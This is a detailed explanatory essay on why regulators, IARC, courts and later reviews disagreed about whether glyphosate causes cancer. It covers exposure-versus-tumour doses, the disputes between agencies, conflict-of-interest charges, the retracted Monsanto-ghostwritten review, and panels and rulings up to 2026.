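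GMWatch was right that the verdicts are compatible, because the JMPR considered only residues in food and did not clear the herbicide for people who mix the concentrate. EPA staff overlooked this limit in 2018 when they listed the JMPR among the bodies whose conclusions matched their own.

IARC and the JMPR still disagreed about some of the science. IARC's working group had counted several benign tumours in rats as evidence, while the JMPR concluded that glyphosate was not carcinogenic in rats. The JMPR could not exclude an effect in mice, but this is a much weaker conclusion than IARC's finding of sufficient evidence in animals.

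### The doses compared

The table sets people's exposures beside the safety limits and the doses at which tumours increased in three of the mouse studies.

| | Milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day |
|---|---|
| American farmer on the day of spraying, absorbed dose estimated from urine | about 0.0001 |
| European diet, cautious estimate | 0.0025–0.003 |
| Sprayer driver, EPA model | 0.02–0.03 |
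| EU limit for workers, absorbed dose | 0.1 |
| Child aged one to two, EPA high estimate | 0.47 |
| EU acceptable daily intake | 0.5 |
| Unprotected worker mixing and loading, EPA's highest estimate | 7 |
| Malignant lymphoma in male mice (Wood) | 810 |
| Haemangiosarcoma in male mice (Atkinson) | 1,000 |
| Kidney tumours in male mice (Knezevich and Hogan) | 4,841 |

The first figure is a rough calculation from Acquavella's farmers, whose urine averaged 3.2 micrograms of glyphosate per litre. The body excretes absorbed glyphosate quickly and mostly unchanged. If a farmer weighs 70 kilograms and passes two litres of urine a day, the absorbed dose is 3.2 × 2 / 70, or about 0.09 micrograms per kilogram. That is at least 200 times lower than the dose the EPA's model gives for a sprayer driver, so either the model is very cautious or these farmers were unusually good at avoiding contact with glyphosate.

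The dietary figure comes from more than 10,000 food samples that European authorities tested between 2012 and 2014. They found measurable glyphosate in 6.3% of the samples and more than the legal limit in 0.2%. Even assuming that foods without measurable residues contained the smallest amount the test could measure, Tarazona and colleagues estimated dietary exposure at 0.5 to 0.6% of the acceptable daily intake, or about 0.2 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult.

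They also describe the EU limits as about four orders of magnitude below the doses that produced tumours. The kidney tumours did occur at about 9,700 times the acceptable daily intake, but the lymphomas in Wood's study occurred at about 1,600 times that intake. Wood's top dose was only about 116 times the exposure of the EPA's most exposed worker. The Ramazzini Institute's newer rat study reported tumours at doses from 0.5 to 50 mg/kg per day, which would remove most of these margins if other laboratories confirmed the finding.

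Such margins are more reassuring if the chemical has a threshold, a dose below which it has no effect on cancer. Tarazona and colleagues assume that glyphosate has one because they do not believe that it starts tumours by reacting with DNA. For chemicals that do, regulators often assume that risk is proportional to dose, so any dose carries some risk. The assessment of glyphosate's risk therefore depends partly on the dispute over whether it damages DNA, which is a dispute about hazard.

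A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In Wood's study, Tarazona and colleagues count malignant lymphoma in 5 of the 51 male mice on 810 milligrams per kilogram, or 10%, and in none of the untreated males. Suppose that glyphosate caused all of these cases, that the risk is proportional to dose, and that people are seven times as sensitive as mice per kilogram, a common adjustment for body size. Then:

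lifetime risk = 7 × (0.10 / 810) × daily dose

This gives about 1 in 390,000 for the European diet, about 1 in 39,000 for the sprayer driver, and 1 in 165 for the unprotected worker at the EPA's highest estimate. The last figure is far too high for any real person because it is based on that exposure every day for life. It also treats glyphosate on the skin like glyphosate in food, although EPA staff estimate that less than 1% passes through the skin and about 30% through the gut. Still, the calculation suggests that consumers would have little to fear from residues even if IARC were right about the mice. That isn't necessarily true for people who handle the concentrate without gloves.

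The distinction between hazard and risk explains even less of the disagreement over the human evidence. IARC's working group based its finding on lymphoma among people who had used glyphosate products in ordinary work. If glyphosate caused some of those lymphomas, it is a risk at real exposures, and a regulator who says otherwise is wrong. The distinction therefore cannot reconcile the two sides' conclusions about the farmers, as it could their conclusions about the mice.

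Members of the EPA's advisory panel also argued that comparing farmers with everyone else might reveal little, because the agency estimates that a young child can receive more glyphosate than a sprayer driver. But those estimates assume a worst case for the child and a more ordinary day for the driver. Acquavella's urine tests found glyphosate far more often in the farmers than in their children, which suggests that spraying does raise exposure, though to levels far below those in the mouse studies.

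### Two opposing judgements

About 100 scientists and policy experts discussed glyphosate and other cases in which official evaluations had diverged at an online workshop in February 2021. In the resulting paper, Chartres and colleagues blamed the glyphosate split on the regulators' handling of the animal evidence, including a failure to run trend tests on all the tumour data. They concluded that neither the different mandates of hazard and risk assessment nor the difference between glyphosate and the products that contain it was a main reason.

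Several of the authors had a stake in that answer. Portier had advised IARC's working group and testified for people suing Monsanto, Kurt Straif had headed the IARC programme that produced the classification, and Daniele Mandrioli worked at the Ramazzini Institute. Sass, the paper's second author, had criticised both EFSA's and the EPA's verdicts when they appeared. All four might prefer to conclude that the regulators misread the evidence rather than that everybody was right.

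The regulators' own documents suggest that differing mandates do not fully explain the split. EFSA defended its reading of the mouse studies by arguing that the laboratories had designed them for pairwise tests and that reviewers should seldom depart from the planned statistics. That argument concerns whether glyphosate caused the tumours, which is a question of hazard, and does not rely on low human exposure.

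Benbrook gives the different questions much more weight. In his view, the EPA was mainly concerned with pure glyphosate in the general public's diet, while IARC also considered the heavier exposures of people who spray the products. He has a stake too, as a paid expert for plaintiffs who sprayed Roundup. Their case is easier if jurors believe the EPA's verdict doesn't apply to the plaintiffs.

Benbrook's account of the EPA is only partly right. In its cancer paper, the agency reviewed the studies of farmers and compared the tumour doses with its estimates for workers, so it considered more than diet. But it assumed large-scale farming in those estimates, and Benbrook is right that a leaking hand-held sprayer can expose its user in ways that a closed tractor cab does not. He is also right that the EPA limited its conclusion to the active ingredient. That limit helps explain the disagreement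 over DNA damage, where products often gave stronger results than glyphosate alone, but not the disagreement over tumours, because the rodent studies that IARC weighed had tested glyphosate itself.

### What the labels leave out

The hazard explanation remains popular partly because IARC's labels need explaining. They grade the strength of the evidence, not potency, so the more dangerous of two chemicals can have the milder label. Suppose dozens of excellent studies prove that one chemical raises the lifetime risk of lymphoma from 2% to 2.1%, while a few poor studies suggest that another doubles it. The first would go into Group 1 and the second perhaps into Group 2B, although the second would be far more dangerous if it did double the risk.

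A shopper who reads "probably carcinogenic" may think it describes the risk of getting cancer from breakfast cereal. IARC put red meat in the same group seven months after glyphosate, and the shared label doesn't show which of the two is more dangerous, or at what amount. Colin Berry, a pathologist who had consulted for Monsanto, complained to Reuters that such reports mainly worry people. His complaint has some merit, but it is about how IARC communicates, not whether its working group read the studies correctly.

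Reassuring verdicts can also mislead. According to GMWatch, Reuters headlined the JMPR's finding "UN experts find weed killer glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer", omitting the finding's reference to diet. A groundskeeper who saw only the headline could reasonably have concluded that the panel had considered people who spray glyphosate for a living.

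## Disputes between the bodies and the interests behind them

On 27 November 2015, two weeks after EFSA announced its verdict, Christopher Portier and 95 other scientists asked the European Commission to disregard it. The dispute that followed was partly about science and partly about motives, and critics of each side have attributed its verdict to money or loyalty rather than evidence.

### The exchange of letters

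*Open letter* (2015) went to Vytenis Andriukaitis, the EU commissioner for health and food safety, with copies to the heads of EFSA, IARC and Germany's BfR. Its signatories, who came from 25 countries, described themselves as independent academic and governmental scientists. They disputed how the reviewers had read the studies, called BfR's decision "not credible" and complained that BfR had not reached it openly. FoodIngredientsFirst reported that they wanted the Commission to call for a new and transparent review.

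EFSA's executive director, Bernhard Url, told the European Parliament in December that the letter was "Facebook science", according to a news story excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project. Url meant that scientists should not settle a question by counting supporters, the way people count likes. That is true, but the letter also contained specific arguments about statistics and control groups, which did not depend on the number of signatures.

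EFSA answered the arguments on 13 January 2016, in a four-page letter with a 14-page annex. EFSA (2016) pointed out that it had published about 6,000 pages of background documents and had invited IARC to observe its experts' discussions of cancer. It also named Sweden as the only country that had dissented. It called IARC's work a "first screening assessment", less comprehensive than its own, and announced that the two bodies had agreed to meet early that year to discuss their differences.

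IARC then made the meeting conditional. Its director, Christopher Wild, spoke to Url by phone on 25 January, and Url offered to correct any misrepresentations. On 5 February Wild (2016) objected that readers could take "screening" to mean preliminary or superficial. He listed 13 points, from EFSA's reply and a fact sheet, that IARC considered wrong or unfairly critical, and asked EFSA to correct them as a sign of good faith before he would confirm the meeting. A week later Wild noted that EFSA had not made the corrections, so the two bodies would not meet privately. He still expected to debate glyphosate with EFSA in the European Parliament on 2 March, and he invited EFSA to send representatives to future IARC evaluations.

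Wild was right about "screening", because IARC's working group had carried out a full hazard evaluation. Some of his other demands were harder to justify. He wanted EFSA to delete its statement that it had assessed key studies IARC had not considered. IARC's group had described those studies but declined to evaluate them, so the statement needed a small correction at most. EFSA did put Wild's letters on its website, as he had also requested.

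### What EU law requires when opinions differ

EU food law has a procedure for such conflicts. Under Article 30 of Regulation 178/2002, the law that created EFSA, the authority had to watch for differences between its opinions and those of other bodies doing similar work. When it found one, it had to contact the other body, make sure both had all the relevant information and identify the disputed points. If the other body was an EU agency, a scientific committee of the Commission or a national authority, the two also had to either resolve the difference or publish a joint document explaining it.

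IARC belongs to the World Health Organization, so EFSA had no duty to produce a joint document with it. EFSA arguably met its remaining duties by inviting IARC's observers and offering a meeting. IARC had no obligations under Article 30, because EU law does not bind it.

The EU has since rewritten the article, and the version in force at the start of 2026, available on EUR-Lex, no longer limits the joint report to European bodies. EFSA and "the other body" must try to resolve any difference. If they fail, they must publish a report on the disputed science, the uncertainties in the data and the reasons for disagreeing, including differences of method. This wording seems broad enough to cover IARC, but the EU can compel only EFSA to take part, so IARC could still refuse if the 2016 dispute happened again.

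Another newer article, 32d, might be more useful for glyphosate. It lets the Commission ask EFSA to commission studies in exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, so an independent laboratory could be asked to repeat the Ramazzini Institute's rat experiment.

### The charges against IARC

Critics' main personal charge was that Portier's part-time work since 2013 for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, made him unfit to advise on a pesticide. IARC replied that he attended only as an invited specialist and drafted no text. The agency created that role as a safeguard, for people who have useful knowledge but also a real or apparent conflict of interest. Portier and his co-authors have said that his work for the group did not concern pesticides.

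Portier's work for lawyers is a more serious matter. Within about ten days of IARC's announcement in March 2015, he agreed to advise a law firm that was preparing claims against Monsanto. He testified in 2017 that he had received about $160,000. Critics complained that the open letter, whose signatories called themselves independent, did not mention this work. He and two co-authors did disclose in their 2016 commentary on the German assessment that they were advising a law firm. The Commission should have known about the arrangement when it read the letter. But Portier made the arrangement after the IARC meeting, so it could have influenced his advice there only if he already expected the work.

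The second charge concerns the text of the monograph. In October 2017 Kate Kelland of Reuters compared a draft of the chapter on animal studies, which had emerged in the litigation, with the published version. She found ten significant changes, each of which deleted a conclusion that glyphosate did not cause tumours or replaced it with a neutral or positive statement. Reuters could not find out who had made the changes.

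IARC at first said only that its drafts were confidential. In 2018 it explained that most of the changes concerned the review by Greim and colleagues, one of whom worked for Monsanto, and that working groups are supposed to revise drafts at the meeting. This is a good answer for most of the ten changes, because once the group had decided that it could not evaluate the studies in that review, it made sense to remove the review's conclusions about them.

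The explanation doesn't cover the deletion of a sentence about the 1983 mouse study. That sentence had reported the pathologists' unanimous view that glyphosate did not cause the kidney tumours. The working group was free to disagree, but the study was so important to its grading of the animal evidence that it should have reported the pathologists' view and explained why it rejected it.

### The charges against the regulators

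BfR's assessment named no authors, so outsiders could not check whether the people who wrote it had conflicts of interest. EFSA answered that the national experts who reviewed the draft worked for public institutions. It invited them to declare their interests, which the law did not require, and published the declarations. IARC, by contrast, lists its participants and discloses relevant interests before each meeting. The lack of names is a reason to trust the German assessment less, but not evidence that anyone had a conflict.

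There is better evidence for the charge of copying. In 2017 journalists and campaigners noticed that long passages of BfR's report matched the manufacturers' application. Stefan Weber, an Austrian specialist in plagiarism, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden of the environmental group Global 2000 then compared the texts in detail for members of the European Parliament, and reported in 2019 that half the text of the chapters on published health studies was plagiarised. The copied text included BfR's explanation of how it had assessed the literature, which the manufacturers had written to describe their own method.

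BfR replied that authorities routinely adopt an applicant's text once they have checked it and agree with it. This is reasonable for summaries of what a laboratory did, but much less so for judgements about whether an independent study is reliable, because a reader cannot tell whether the regulator reached the judgement itself or merely failed to object to it. However, BfR's rebuttal of IARC cannot have come from the application, which the manufacturers submitted before IARC had evaluated glyphosate.

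At the EPA, the charge is mainly against Jess Rowland, who chaired the internal committee that cleared glyphosate in 2015 and had observed the IARC meeting earlier that year. In an email released in court documents in 2017, a Monsanto employee described a phone call with Rowland about a separate glyphosate review planned by a US health agency. According to the email, Rowland said he should get a medal if he could "kill" the review. The health agency put its review aside and did not publish a draft until 2019.

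The email is a second-hand account by someone who may have wanted to impress colleagues. It also concerns another agency's review, not the EPA's reading of the tumour data. Even so, an official judging a company's product should not have discussed with that company how to stop that review.

Monsanto also campaigned against IARC directly. The House Science Committee Democrats (2018) accused the company of ghostwriting articles, setting up front groups and trying to silence scientists. Their report was partisan, but it drew on Monsanto's own emails. The campaign may have affected what the public and politicians thought of IARC, but it was a response to the working group's verdict and so had no effect on it.

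### The Williams review

In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a long review of the safety of Roundup and glyphosate by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto. They concluded that under present and expected conditions of use there was "no potential for Roundup herbicide to pose a health risk to humans".

Monsanto emails that emerged in court in 2017 suggest that the company's employees did much of the writing of the Williams, Kroes and Munro paper. In a May 2000 email quoted in The New Lede's *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025), Lisa Drake of Monsanto government affairs thanked seven colleagues for three years of work that included "data collection, writing, review". Drake expected the paper to be regarded as "the" reference, and Monsanto planned to use it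 to defend Roundup. In 2015 the Monsanto scientist William Heydens proposed saving money on a new paper by writing it in-house and having outside experts "edit & sign their names so to speak". He said the company had handled Williams, Kroes and Munro the same way.

Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says Monsanto's part in the paper "did not rise to the level of authorship" (Undark, 2026). The paper's acknowledgements thank Monsanto scientists for discussions and for "significant contributions" to the exposure estimates, but do not say that anyone at the company wrote any of the text. Williams's employer, New York Medical College, looked into the matter quickly in 2017 and found no evidence of ghostwriting. That finding is hard to reconcile with Heydens's email, although the email is a recollection written 15 years after the paper and does not show who wrote which parts.

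The paper stayed in print for eight more years. Alexander Kaurov and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes found that it was among the most-cited 0.1% of academic papers on glyphosate, and that researchers and policymakers kept citing it uncritically after 2017. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports 614 citations. Government agencies that used the paper included the EPA and the Canadian Forest Service, according to the Center for Biological Diversity and TerraDaily.

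Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the paper in July 2025, and it published the retraction at the end of November. Martin van den Berg, its co-editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that nobody had complained to him before. In the retraction notice, he wrote that Monsanto employees had apparently co-written the paper without being named, and that its authors may have received undisclosed payments. He also objected that the paper based its conclusions about cancer only on Monsanto's unpublished studies, although other studies existed.

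Sixty-six researchers want the retraction reversed. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues call the retraction censorship because van den Berg identified no scientific error or fraud. They say that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so the company could not have shared them, and that Williams, Kroes and Munro disclosed this limitation. They also argue that later reviewers who had those studies reached the same conclusion.

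This fairly defends the authors' conduct, but not their conclusion. The missing studies included Atkinson's and Sugimoto's work on mice, and the review could not rule out a risk without considering the blood-vessel tumours in those studies. Authorship alone justifies the retraction, because readers gave the paper weight in the belief that outsiders had written it.

The later reviews are also less independent than Borgert and colleagues suggest. Helmut Greim, who wrote one of them in 2015, signed their editorial. Williams wrote another with other experts in 2016, and the journal corrected it two years later because the authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's involvement. Ten of the editorial's 66 signatories declare recent jobs, consulting or legal work related to glyphosate. The other side has interests too. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which the editorial links to litigation campaigns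 against industry, paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's study.

Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis is examining Greim's review and the 2013 review of genotoxicity tests by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. Jason MacLean, who has joined Kaurov and Oreskes in urging the journal to seek the papers' retraction, has been an expert witness for plaintiffs. Kirkland denies any ghostwriting and says he and Kier deliberately ignored suggestions from manufacturers. Bayer points out that Greim's review listed a Monsanto employee as an author.

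Heydens named Greim, Kier and Kirkland as possible signatories in his email, but the email is weak evidence against these two papers because he was proposing a new article, and Kier and Kirkland's paper had appeared two years earlier. The publisher has not disclosed what other information it received.

### What the EPA says about the paper

An EPA spokesman told The New Lede that the agency "has never relied on this specific article" for its conclusions on glyphosate. But Ajasa notes in *A retracted study on Roundup reignites debate over its potential cancer risk* that the EPA cited the retracted article in its 2016 review. The agency's press secretary, Brigit Hirsch, said that staff had used it to find other studies and that the EPA does not rely directly on review articles when assessing pesticides. Health Canada likewise said that the retraction did not affect its conclusions, according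 to DTN's *Glyphosate Once Again in Science Debate* (2025).

The EPA is probably right about the Williams paper, because its staff had the laboratory reports for nearly all the rodent studies they assessed. Hirsch's general statement goes too far, though, because the staff used Greim's review for the one study whose report they lacked. Kaurov told Ajasa that the EPA still relies on many papers that rely on Williams, and that no decision can therefore avoid its influence. That objection would be strong if the later papers had taken their data from the review, but the tumour counts come from the laboratories' own records, so the retraction does not change them.

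### Removing the tainted sources

A conflict of interest can explain a verdict only if the person or document involved contributed to that verdict and the verdict would have been different otherwise. The table applies that test to each case.

| Removed | Part in the verdict | Likely effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Portier | Advised IARC's group but could not draft or vote | Probably none |
| Edits to IARC's draft | Removed opinions that glyphosate had not caused tumours | At most a lower animal grade |
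| Text that BfR copied | Half of its chapters on published health studies | Possibly a higher human grade |
| Rowland | Chaired the EPA's 2015 committee | None |
| Williams review | The EPA cited it | None |
| Greim's and Kier and Kirkland's reviews | Filled gaps in the EPA's files | One fewer rodent study and some fewer genotoxicity tests |
| All registrant studies | Supplied nearly all the animal evidence | Every body loses its grounds for its animal grade |

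Portier might have influenced the animal grade by arguing for trend tests, but the group did not need him to suggest them. EFSA itself observed that the earlier EPA and FAO/WHO evaluations IARC drew on had already included a trend test. Even if he or the edits did raise the grade from "limited" to "sufficient", IARC could still have reached Group 2A through its mechanistic evidence.

The EPA's verdict depended even less on particular individuals. A committee had already cleared glyphosate in 1991, nine years before the Williams paper and 24 years before Rowland's telephone call. Other staff reached much the same conclusion in 2016 and again in 2017, after Rowland had retired.

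BfR's copying is the case most likely to have affected the outcome. If BfR's staff had written their own assessments of the published studies, more of the EU's experts might have graded the human evidence "limited", which would have supported Category 2. Sweden's dissent shows that this was possible. But the other countries' experts gave their own reasons for discounting the link with lymphoma.

Removing all the registrant studies would change much more, for IARC as well as the regulators. IARC would have one adequate rat study left, which found no significant increase in tumours, so its grade for the animal evidence would fall to "inadequate". Glyphosate would probably go into Group 2B, unless the mechanistic evidence raised it to 2A. The EPA would have to choose "inadequate information", and the EU would leave glyphosate unclassified but could no longer call it an unlikely hazard.

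IARC's case from animal studies therefore depends on tumours that manufacturers' laboratories found and reported. Company funding did not keep those results out of the files, but it could still have affected which tests companies ran and how their scientists interpreted the results. The difference between industry and academic findings on DNA damage gives some reason to think it did.

The disputes also involved interests other than money. The EPA had defended its classification for more than two decades, and both EFSA and IARC had reputations to protect by the time they exchanged letters. These interests could make a body slower to admit a mistake. They explain the failure to meet in 2016 better than they explain the verdicts, which the bodies had already reached.

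## What later panels, courts and reviews made of the same evidence

Since 2016, several more bodies have reviewed the evidence on glyphosate or the EPA's account of it. They had mostly the same rodent studies and the same few studies of farmers, though those that met after November 2017 also had the update from the Agricultural Health Study (AHS). Two of the bodies were courts, which judge whether an agency or a company followed the law, not whether a chemical causes cancer.

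| Body | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's Scientific Advisory Panel | December 2016 | Did EPA staff interpret the evidence properly? | Divided on cancer, critical of the method |
| European Chemicals Agency | 2017 and 2022 | Does glyphosate meet the legal criteria for a carcinogen? | No |
| Ninth Circuit appeals court | June 2022 | Did the EPA justify "not likely"? | No |
| EFSA | July 2023 | Does any problem rule out renewing its approval? | No |
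| US Supreme Court | June 2026 | Can state law require a cancer warning on the label if the EPA does not? | No |
| National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences | November 2026 | Is exposure associated with cancer? | Yes, but chance remains possible |

### The EPA's advisory panel

The Scientific Advisory Panel met in Arlington, Virginia, from 13 to 16 December 2016. The EPA asked the panel's 15 members, most of them from universities, to comment on the cancer paper that its pesticide office had published in September. They heard from EFSA, Germany's BfR, farm groups, campaign groups and seven speakers for Monsanto. The public file held comments on behalf of more than 260,000 people.

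In *FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel Meeting Minutes and Final Report No. 2017-01* (2017), the panel agreed with EPA staff that there is no convincing evidence of mutations in animals that swallow glyphosate. It left open whether products containing glyphosate damage DNA. One member wanted the staff to consider the Colombian study of people living near aerial spraying.

The panel disagreed about the rodent studies. Some members thought the tumour findings were false positives, because they did not recur consistently and random assignment of the animals would have produced about as many significant results. Others saw enough evidence to call glyphosate a weak rodent carcinogen or a tumour promoter.

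A promoter speeds up the growth of tumours that would have started anyway. It doesn't have to damage DNA, so this theory could explain both the tumours and the negative mutation tests. Researchers usually test for promotion by giving animals a small dose of a chemical known to start tumours, then feeding some of them the suspected promoter for months and checking whether those animals develop more tumours than the rest. The panel reported that nobody had tested the theory directly, and other members dismissed it as speculative.

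The panel members did not settle this argument, and some later continued it in journals. Two members, Kenny Crump and Daniel Zelterman, published the 2020 analysis of how many significant results chance would produce. Members who disagreed with the EPA cited a public comment in which Christopher Portier had pooled the mouse studies, using an early version of the approach he published in 2020.

The panel was more united about the EPA's method, concluding that the evaluation appeared to depart from the agency's own 2005 guidelines in several ways. Staff had wanted a significant pairwise test as well as a significant trend, although the guidelines accept either. The panel also thought staff had relied too much on historical controls, which they should normally ignore unless a study's own controls were clearly unreliable.

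Many members also objected to discounting tumours at doses above the "limit dose" of 1,000 milligrams per kilogram. A few disagreed with the panel's complaint that the EPA's approach was not cautious enough to protect public health. They said that caution is not necessarily a scientific goal, and that a test with the usual 5% false-positive rate is good enough.

Panel members also disagreed about how to classify glyphosate. Friedland (2022) recounts in *NRDC v. USEPA*, the appeals court ruling on the EPA's decision, that many members thought the EPA had not provided convincing evidence that glyphosate does not cause cancer. They considered the rodent studies alone to be suggestive evidence, the wording of the EPA's middle category. Others defended "not likely". The panel's report mostly refers to "some" and "other" members without counting them, so it does not show whether either side had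 a majority. Some members may have thought both that the tumours were due to chance and that the EPA staff broke their own rules in saying so.

The EPA's own Office of Research and Development had made a similar criticism in December 2015, when it told the pesticide office that it disagreed with "not likely". It objected that the pesticide office sorted the studies of people into "causal" and "not causal", although the agency's guidelines recognise degrees in between. This disagreement within the EPA was much like the one between the EPA and IARC. Neither the research office's objection nor the panel's report changed the verdict, and the revised paper of December 2017 contained few alterations.

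### The European reviews after 2015

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) handles the EU's legal classifications of chemicals. EU countries nominate the members of its Committee for Risk Assessment, which considers only hazard, not risk, in this work. In March 2017 the committee concluded that glyphosate can seriously damage the eyes and is toxic to aquatic life, but that the evidence did not meet the criteria for classifying it as a carcinogen, a mutagen or a reproductive toxicant. It reached the same conclusions in May 2022, when it could also draw on the AHS update and the pooled cohorts of farmers.

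The 2022 opinion is better evidence than the 2017 one, because Germany, whose BfR had drafted the disputed 2015 assessment, also prepared the proposal for the 2017 opinion. Besides containing copied text, the 2015 assessment cites the since-retracted Williams review around 40 times, according to a *Le Monde* finding reported by Common Dreams. France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden drafted the assessment for the 2022 opinion. Sweden, the only country to dissent in 2015, this time joined the others in proposing no cancer classification. The four countries still depended on a dossier that the manufacturers had compiled.

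EFSA then reviewed glyphosate for the next renewal of its approval. In July 2023 it reported no "critical areas of concern", its term for problems that affect every proposed use and so prevent approval. However, it could not finish assessing the dietary risk to consumers, and it lacked toxicity data on one ingredient of the commercial product the applicants had submitted as their example. EFSA adopted ECHA's classification on cancer, so the two verdicts should count as one reading of the cancer evidence.

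The European Commission renewed glyphosate's approval until 2033, a decision that The Daily Signal's *The Truth About Glyphosate* mentions with approval. The Commission decided alone because the member states had twice failed to reach the required majority for or against renewal.

Under EU pesticide law, an ingredient classified as a Category 1A or 1B carcinogen cannot normally be approved unless people's exposure to it is negligible. This rule is based on hazard, although European regulators are often said to care only about risk. IARC's grades would have pointed to Category 1B. If ECHA's committee had agreed with them, glyphosate would probably have left the European market, even if everyone had thought the actual risk to farmers was tiny.

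### The Ninth Circuit ruling

In January 2020 the EPA issued an interim decision on glyphosate, finding "no risks to human health" from current uses. The Rural Coalition, an alliance of farming and farmworker groups, and several environmental organisations asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to overturn it. Monsanto and growers' associations joined the case on the EPA's side. The court ruled on 17 June 2022.

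Judges in such a case ask whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate for the agency's conclusion, even if someone else could conclude the opposite. They do not weigh the studies afresh. This test is fairly lenient, but the agency's reasoning must also be consistent, and the EPA lost because its reasoning was not.

Under the EPA's 2005 guidelines, which it had committed itself to following, "not likely to be carcinogenic" is appropriate when the data are robust enough to decide that there is "no basis for human hazard concern". Yet the EPA had written in the same paper that it could not determine whether glyphosate was associated with non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL). Friedland, writing for the three judges, held that an agency cannot treat its inability to reach a conclusion as grounds for a reassuring one. She cited a 2015 case in which the court had rejected the EPA's argument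 that inconclusive studies showed that the insecticide sulfoxaflor did not unreasonably harm bees.

Strong evidence of one kind can outweigh a weak signal in another. If dozens of good animal and genetic studies had found no sign of harm, a few ambiguous studies of farmers might not matter. The court therefore had to examine how the EPA had assessed the animal studies.

EPA staff had given five reasons for attributing none of the tumours to glyphosate, and Friedland found that two of them conflicted with the guidelines. The first relied on historical controls, the control groups from earlier studies. The guidelines allow these data to strengthen the evidence that a chemical caused a tumour as well as weaken it, so a few cases of a normally very rare tumour become more suspicious. The EPA used the comparison only to dismiss tumours. After the advisory panel complained, staff printed more of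 the historical data but did not change how they used them.

The other reason was the lack of significant pairwise results. The EPA replied, correctly, that a significant trend does not by itself prove that a chemical caused the tumours. But the guidelines recommend both tests to judge whether chance is a plausible explanation, and the EPA did not coherently explain why a non-significant pairwise result should cancel a significant trend. Friedland did not examine the remaining three reasons. She wrote that the EPA had relied on the two faulty ones so often that nobody could know what it would have concluded without them.

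The EPA's fallback argument, that the tumours appeared only at doses far above human exposure, also failed. Under the guidelines, the EPA can call a chemical "not likely" to cause cancer below a certain dose only when scientists understand its mode of action well enough to say that a necessary step towards the tumour would not happen below that dose. The chemical might then get two labels, "likely" above the dose and "not likely" below it. The EPA had offered neither a mode of action nor a second label. It also had not shown that the high doses were so toxic that they distorted the results, which is the only ground the guidelines give for ignoring tumours at the top dose.

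The agency's testing manual merely advises that the highest dose "need not exceed" the limit dose. Friedland saw nothing in the manual to support disregarding results when a laboratory goes higher.

This last part of the ruling is the easiest for the EPA to fix. It could adopt the EU reviewers' argument about toxic doses for the kidney tumours, though not for the tumours in Atkinson's and Wood's studies. The contradiction over NHL is harder to fix by rewording. The agency would have to either reach a conclusion about the human studies, which the newer cohort results might allow, or choose another category.

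The judges cancelled the human-health part of the decision and sent it back to the agency. They did not find that glyphosate causes cancer, and they accepted that the EPA might arrive at the same verdict again, though its explanation would have to be very different. They also declined to take glyphosate off the market, calling that disproportionate and highly disruptive. (They found separately that the EPA had broken the Endangered Species Act.)

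In September 2022 the EPA withdrew the rest of the interim decision. It said at the time that its scientific findings had not changed, including its finding that glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer in humans. Since then the agency has had no valid formal explanation for its position on cancer.

### The federal reviews of November 2026

In late 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services asked for another review of the evidence. According to NIEHS, the request went to its toxicology division and covered possible cancer and damage to male reproductive health. The department's head, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has campaigned against glyphosate for about a decade and once helped to represent a plaintiff against Monsanto. In February 2026, however, he supported President Trump's push to increase glyphosate production.

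The cancer team wrote one protocol for the animal studies and another for the human studies, setting out beforehand how it would find and judge them. Outside experts reviewed both drafts. According to the dates given by Lunn and colleagues, this took under two months for each. The animal protocol was final on 18 March 2026 and the human one on 6 April. Critics had long complained that IARC does not commit to its methods in advance, so the protocols were an improvement.

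The team's protocols were originally meant to end in "level-of-evidence conclusions", formal grades much like IARC's "sufficient" and "limited". NIEHS then announced that the team would write journal articles instead, and that the manuscripts would not use the grading steps. It gave no further reason. The team therefore followed written rules for judging the studies but had none for wording its conclusions.

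Three preprints appeared online in November 2026, one on animals, one on people and a summary. None contains new experiments. The human review covers cancers of the blood, bone marrow and lymphatic system, with most of the data on non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL). *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) reports that the review's main chart shows NHL results from six studies. The review team rated two of them, the Agricultural Health Study and the InterLymph pool of case-control studies, as high quality and the others as moderate or low. Neither of those two shows a clear increase in NHL as a whole.

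The reviewers nevertheless found "a positive association" between glyphosate-based herbicides and this group of cancers. They added that different studies found increases in different types of NHL, so "chance cannot be reasonably ruled out". They also concluded that exposure "is associated with carcinogenic effects in human-relevant animal models". In their summary, they combined the human and animal evidence and wrote that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", although the responses were generally small and "not uniformly replicated across studies".

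One sentence in the human review sounds stronger than it probably is. The reviewers write that they saw associations with an increased risk in all the studies. If this means that every study found an increase in at least one type of cancer, it is not surprising. Suppose that a study reports on ten types and that glyphosate affects none of them. Each estimate then has about an even chance of being above 1, so the chance that at least one of the ten is above 1 is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. The chance that at least one is significantly raised is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. (The estimates within a study are not fully independent, so these figures are rough.)

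Readers on each side took the findings as support for their own view. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) describes them as dramatically different from the EPA's. Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post story, quotes Cynthia Curl, a public health professor at Boise State University, as saying that the reviews essentially showed "sufficient carcinogenicity in animals and probable evidence in humans". The epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, who writes as Health Nerd, thought that the reviews "basically agree with me" and with the EPA and European regulators that any risk is slight and uncertain.

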